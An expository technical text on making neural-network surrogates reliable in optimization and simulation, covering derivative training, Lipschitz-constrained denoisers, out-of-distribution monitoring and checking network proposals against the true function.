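Some remedies, such as crude forces for molecules or delayed actions for robots, suit one kind of problem, but others work in almost any field. An engineer can add derivatives to the training data, limit how steep the network can be, watch for inputs unlike the data, or check the network's proposals against the true function. Two other general methods are projecting the gradient onto directions in which the data vary and training a surrogate to give low predictions away from its data, but both keep a search close to known designs.

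### Training on derivatives

Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, added known derivatives to the usual training criterion:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert g_i - \nabla f(x_i)\bigr\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

Here $g_i$ is the true gradient at $x_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the gradients. Chemists do the same when they train on forces. The gradients include slopes in directions along which the training inputs never vary.

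For a network with many outputs, the full Jacobian may be too large to compute at every training step. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore match only its product with a random vector, drawing a new vector each time.

On six of seven standard test functions, the method cut the test error, often by orders of magnitude. The exception was Ackley's function, which is covered in small bumps. With few training points, the slopes of the bumps were a poor guide to the function's overall shape, and ordinary training did better.

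Berguin (2024), in *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks*, tested whether training on derivatives also helps an optimizer, using the Rosenbrock function:

$$y = (1 - x_1)^2 + 100\,(x_2 - x_1^2)^2$$

The Rosenbrock function has a long curved valley with an almost flat floor, and its minimum is at $(1, 1)$. Berguin trained one network on values alone and another on values and derivatives, using 181 points. An optimizer got trapped on both networks because slight undulations along the valley floor created false minima. Training on derivatives made the undulations smaller but did not remove them.

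This happens because squared error gives too little weight to small errors where the slope is nearly flat. Over the range tested, the true slope reaches about 4,800, but near the minimum it can be as small as 0.2. An error of 0.2 there is enough to cancel the slope, yet a 1% error at the steepest point adds over 50,000 times as much to the loss. Berguin's remedy, called polishing, trains the network further with up to 1,000 times more weight on derivatives close to zero. After polishing, the optimizer found the minimum almost exactly. However, this was a single test with two inputs, and polishing needs training points in the flat region.

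The derivatives also have to be fairly accurate. When Berguin computed them by finite differences with larger and larger steps, the benefit disappeared at an average error of about 7%, and beyond that it was better to leave them out.

Accurate derivatives limit how far an optimizer can end up from the true optimum. Suppose the true objective has a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere, and the surrogate's gradient is off by at most $\delta$. Where the surrogate's gradient is zero, the true gradient has magnitude at most $\delta$, so that point lies within $\delta/c$ of the true optimum. Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for surrogates of physical equations in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*. The inputs and outputs of these surrogates are whole fields, such as the temperature across a plate.

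They tested the idea on inverse problems, in which the task is to infer an unknown input from a few measurements of the output. For a model of diffusion and chemical reaction, an ordinary network trained on 512 examples had an error of 42.8%, compared with 15.1% for a network that also learned derivatives. With 4,096 examples, the errors were nearly equal, at 14.4% and 13.0%. For turbulent flow, more data improved the ordinary network's predictions much more than its derivatives or inverse solutions.

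To achieve these gains, each training step took over 100 times as much computing time as in ordinary training, or 12 to 36 times as much with a less accurate shortcut. The trained network takes no longer to run than before. Training also requires the true derivatives, which are easy to compute with an adjoint but may be impossible to get from old software or a laboratory experiment. *Derivative-Informed Training of Neural Operators On-the-Fly via Sketched Tangent Consistency* (2026) proposes a way to avoid computing and storing the derivatives in advance when the governing equations are known.

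### Limiting how steep the network can be

A Lipschitz constraint limits $L$, the stretching factor that determines how fast errors can grow in a rollout. It is most useful when a program applies the same map $T$ repeatedly until it reaches a fixed point, an input that $T$ leaves unchanged.

If $L$ is below 1, the map is called a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. Suppose $p$ and $q$ were both fixed points. Then

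$$\lVert p - q\rVert = \lVert T(p) - T(q)\rVert \le L\,\lVert p - q\rVert$$

which is possible only if the distance between them is zero. A fixed point must exist because each step is at most $L$ times as long as the one before, so the total distance travelled is finite and the sequence settles somewhere. After $k$ steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most $L^k$ times what it was at the start. With $L = 0.9$, it shrinks a thousandfold within 66 steps.

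The fixed point may still be wrong, since a map that turns every image grey is also a contraction. *Plug-and-Play image reconstruction is a convergent regularization method* (2022) uses a bound on this error. If one application of $T$ moves the right answer by $\varepsilon$, the fixed point lies within $\varepsilon/(1-L)$ of the right answer. The same bound applies to the error of a very long rollout. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $L = 0.99$, the bound is 0.1.

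Image reconstruction shows how much accuracy the constraint can cost. To sharpen a blurred photograph $y$, the plug-and-play method repeats

$$x_{k+1} = D\bigl(x_k - \gamma A^\top(Ax_k - y)\bigr)$$

where $A$ is the blur, $\gamma$ is a step size and $D$ is a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. The inner part adjusts the image so that blurring it would reproduce the photograph more closely. Engineers train the denoiser separately, so the same one works for many tasks, but its training does not prepare it for repeated use on its own output.

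Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury (2025), in *Viscosity Stabilized Plug-and-Play Reconstruction*, ran such loops for 10,000 iterations. With the Restormer denoiser, image quality rose to 27.2 decibels and then fell to 8.1, far below the 24.2 of the blurred input. (A 10-decibel drop means ten times the squared error.) Stopping at the peak would have avoided this decline, but finding the peak requires the true image.

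A constrained denoiser prevents this. *On the Contractivity of Plug-and-Play Operators* (Athalye, Chaudhury and Kumar, 2023) uses the contraction theorem to prove that the loop converges for symmetric denoisers under mild conditions. Computing a large network's exact Lipschitz constant is generally intractable, so designers either build a limit on it into the network or penalize steepness at the training images.

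Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Trainable Nonexpansive Denoisers for Contractive Image Reconstruction*, built contraction into their reconstruction method. Their denoiser replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, and the network only chooses the weights. After about 20 iterations they freeze the weights. The weights are positive, add up to 1 for each pixel and are the same in both directions between any two pixels, so averaging with the frozen weights cannot increase the distance between two images. It shrinks every difference except a uniform one in brightness, which the step that fits the photograph shrinks. The whole loop is therefore a contraction once the weights are frozen.

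When applied once to noisy images, their denoiser scored 0.7 to 0.8 decibels below an unconstrained network, or about 17% to 21% more squared error. That test used a version without the final adjustment that makes the weights symmetric, so the guaranteed version may score slightly lower. The table gives average scores for removing nine kinds of blur. LipDSNN is the constrained network from *Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022).

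| Method | Limit on the denoiser | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| GSPnP | Each denoising step lowers an explicit learned function | 29.09 |
| CoCo-DRUNet | Penalty at the training images | 28.61 |
| Sinha, Banerjee and colleagues | Built in | 28.29 |
| SPC-DRUNet | Penalty at the training images | 27.77 |
| LipDSNN | Built in | 26.43 |
| Total variation | No network | 26.26 |

The older built-in limit reduced accuracy so much that LipDSNN barely beat a classical method with no network. The newer design recovered most of the lost accuracy. Penalties at the training images often allow better scores, but they provide no guarantee on other images, and both penalized denoisers diverged on one image that the loop was enlarging threefold. Adversarial training of a world model has the same limitation, because it reduces steepness only near the training data.

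A contraction is the wrong choice for some systems. In a weather model with $L$ below 1, small differences in starting conditions would shrink over time, whereas in the real atmosphere they grow. Limiting the size of a slope also does not make it accurate. A network whose slope cannot exceed 1 in size can still have a slope of −0.5 where the true slope is 0.5.

### Detecting departure from the data

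A program can also monitor the network and stop, or switch to a slower method, when an input looks unfamiliar.

A common way to monitor an embedded network is to train an ensemble, a set of networks with different random initial weights, and check how much they disagree. Disagreement can reveal slopes left over from the initial weights but not a wrong trend that all the networks share, as in the earlier comparisons.

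Another method trains the network to predict a variance $\sigma^2$ along with its answer $\mu$, by minimizing

$$\frac{(y - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2$$

The best $\sigma^2$ at a given input is the average squared error there. Training doesn't determine $\sigma^2$ away from the data, so the network extrapolates it like any other output. In the image experiments of Kang and colleagues, $\sigma^2$ rose on unfamiliar inputs, as it should. But if $\ln\sigma^2$ slopes downward at the edge of the data, the network can predict smaller errors as its actual errors grow.

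Density models estimate the probability density of the training data at each input. In many dimensions, an input can have a high density without being typical. If the data follow a normal distribution with 1,000 independent components, each with variance 1, nearly all points lie about 32 units from the centre. The density at the centre is about $10^{217}$ times higher than at a typical point, yet almost no data lie near it. A monitor that flags only low densities would therefore accept the centre, so it needs to flag unusually high densities too.

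All three methods usually monitor inputs or predicted values, so they can miss a wrong slope at an input close to the training data. Comparing the gradients of several networks checks the slope more directly. Optimization also weakens any monitor. If a program subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the predicted score, the optimizer searches for designs with high scores and low uncertainty, including designs for which the surrogate's prediction is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

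### Checking proposals against the truth

The safest method is to use the network to propose each step and accept the step only if it improves the true function's value. In the earlier design example, with quality $2x - x^2$, an unchecked optimizer passed the true optimum at $x = 1$ and ended with a quality of −3. With the check, it would stop at the optimum, because the next proposed step, to $x = 1.04$, would lower the quality from 1 to 0.9984.

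If the check is exact, the program never accepts a false improvement, so the final design cannot be worse than the first, however bad the network is. The quality of the network affects how many evaluations of the true function the search needs, and therefore how fast it runs.

Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, compared ways of using a network in a search that has no access to exact derivatives. Their basic method estimates gradients by finite differences. In the assisted version, each successful ordinary step leads to the following procedure:

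1. Train a small network on the values and finite-difference gradients that the search has already computed.
2. Take a step along the network's gradient and evaluate the true function there.
3. If the function has fallen enough, accept the step and propose another from the new point.
4. At the first failure, return to the ordinary method.

With $n$ inputs, a finite-difference gradient takes $n + 1$ evaluations, and using the network wastes at most one evaluation per ordinary step, which is at most about 6% for 16 inputs. The table shows how many of 117 test problems, built from thirteen functions, each method solved to high accuracy.

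| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Finite differences | 67 |
| Finite differences with checked network proposals | 84 |
| The same, with a network trained only on values | 66 |
| Network gradient in place of finite differences | 65 |
| Quadratic models | 88 |
| Quadratic models with checked network proposals | 86 |
| Py-BOBYQA, an established solver | 103 |

The method that replaced finite differences with the network's gradient also tested each step on the true function. None of the gradient-based steps passed, so the program fell back on finite differences 678 times. The check prevented harm but could not make the gradient useful. Similarly, Giovannelli and colleagues found that surrogate gradients did not significantly improve a quasi-Newton optimizer.

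Training the network on gradients mattered as much as how the program used it. When the training criterion included finite-difference gradients, 70% of the network's proposals passed the test, compared with 15% when it didn't.

A checked network can still make a search slightly worse, as the drop from 88 to 86 shows. The extra evaluations use up part of the budget, and a step that lowers the function now may lead toward a poorer minimum. The established solver's lead suggests that a network mainly helps a weak method. On one function with a narrow curved valley, however, the assisted method solved seven of nine problems and the established solver only four.

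Bian and Xie also found that a proposal was more likely to fail when the network's gradient was long relative to the finite-difference gradient. In the quarter of cases with the lowest ratio of the two lengths, 48% of proposals passed, compared with 4.5% in the quarter with the highest. Measures of how the training points were spread out did not predict failure. Skipping proposals that looked likely to fail brought no benefit in these tests, because a failed proposal wastes only one evaluation.

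Noise can make the check reject every step. Bian and Xie simulated a stockroom with random demand, where the cost varied by 1.6% between runs. Finite differences over a very short distance amplified this variation, so each estimated slope was off by about 35 when the true slopes were around 1. With these slopes, the acceptance rule required the cost to fall by about 1,250, which was impossible because it started at about 222. In a typical run, the search returned its starting design with or without the network. Adapting the search to noisy evaluations lowered the cost by 10.4, and adding the network lowered it no further.

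Sampling has a similar check, called the Metropolis test. Suppose a chemist wants to sample arrangements of atoms with the correct probabilities at temperature $T$. The program gives the atoms random velocities, moves them for 50 steps with the network's forces, and then calculates the true energy once. It accepts the new arrangement with probability

$$\min\bigl(1,\ e^{-\Delta H/k_BT}\bigr)$$

where $\Delta H$ is the change in the true total energy, including the energy of motion. Otherwise it counts the old arrangement again. The standard time-stepping formula works equally well forward and backward, even with wrong forces, so the test can correct the probabilities exactly. Over a long enough run, the sample is right as long as the proposals can reach every arrangement.

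In the earlier example, a network predicted that breaking a bond takes 0.2 electronvolts, when it really takes 4. A path that breaks this bond keeps the total energy computed with the network nearly constant, so the true total rises by about 3.8 electronvolts. At 500 kelvin, the program would accept the broken molecule about once in $10^{38}$ attempts. A poor network slows the run by causing many rejections, and a short run may miss arrangements that the network rarely proposes. Because the program keeps resetting the velocities, the method gives correct averages but not rates, such as how fast molecules diffuse.

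### When nobody can query the truth

Sometimes the true function is unavailable, as when a photograph is blurred and no sharp copy exists. A second network is a weak substitute because it may share the first one's errors. A less accurate method with known behavior is often a better safeguard.

Sinha, Mukherjee and Chaudhury used a classical reconstruction method $S$ that is known to be a contraction. Its fixed point $p$ is a reasonable image, though not the best available. If $T$ is one pass of the loop with the network denoiser, their program computes

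$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \theta)\,T(x_k) + \theta\,S(x_k)$$

It measures the factors $\eta$ and $\beta$ by which $T$ and $S$ change the distance to $p$. If $\eta$ is at most 1, it sets $\theta$ to zero. Otherwise it uses $\theta = (\eta - 1)/(\eta - \beta)$, which is just enough to stop the distance from growing. With $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, the two methods get equal weight.

With Restormer, the score after 10,000 iterations was 26.9 decibels instead of 8.1, and the loop did not diverge for any combination of denoiser and task. It took about two and a half times as long. In practice, $\theta$ is also capped to keep the classical method from dominating, and the guarantee does not hold whenever the cap applies.

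If the equations governing a physical problem are known, a program can also check the network's solution by substituting it into them and measuring the mismatch. This usually takes much less computation than solving the equations. A small mismatch means a small error only if the solution is not very sensitive to small changes in the equations.

As a fallback, an engineer can keep the search close to the data. In tests by Bian and Xie, the network's largest gradient error rose from about 5.5% of a typical slope within a radius of 0.01 to 157% within a radius of 3.2. Shrinking the region further would probably not have helped much, because the error was already levelling off at the smallest radii.
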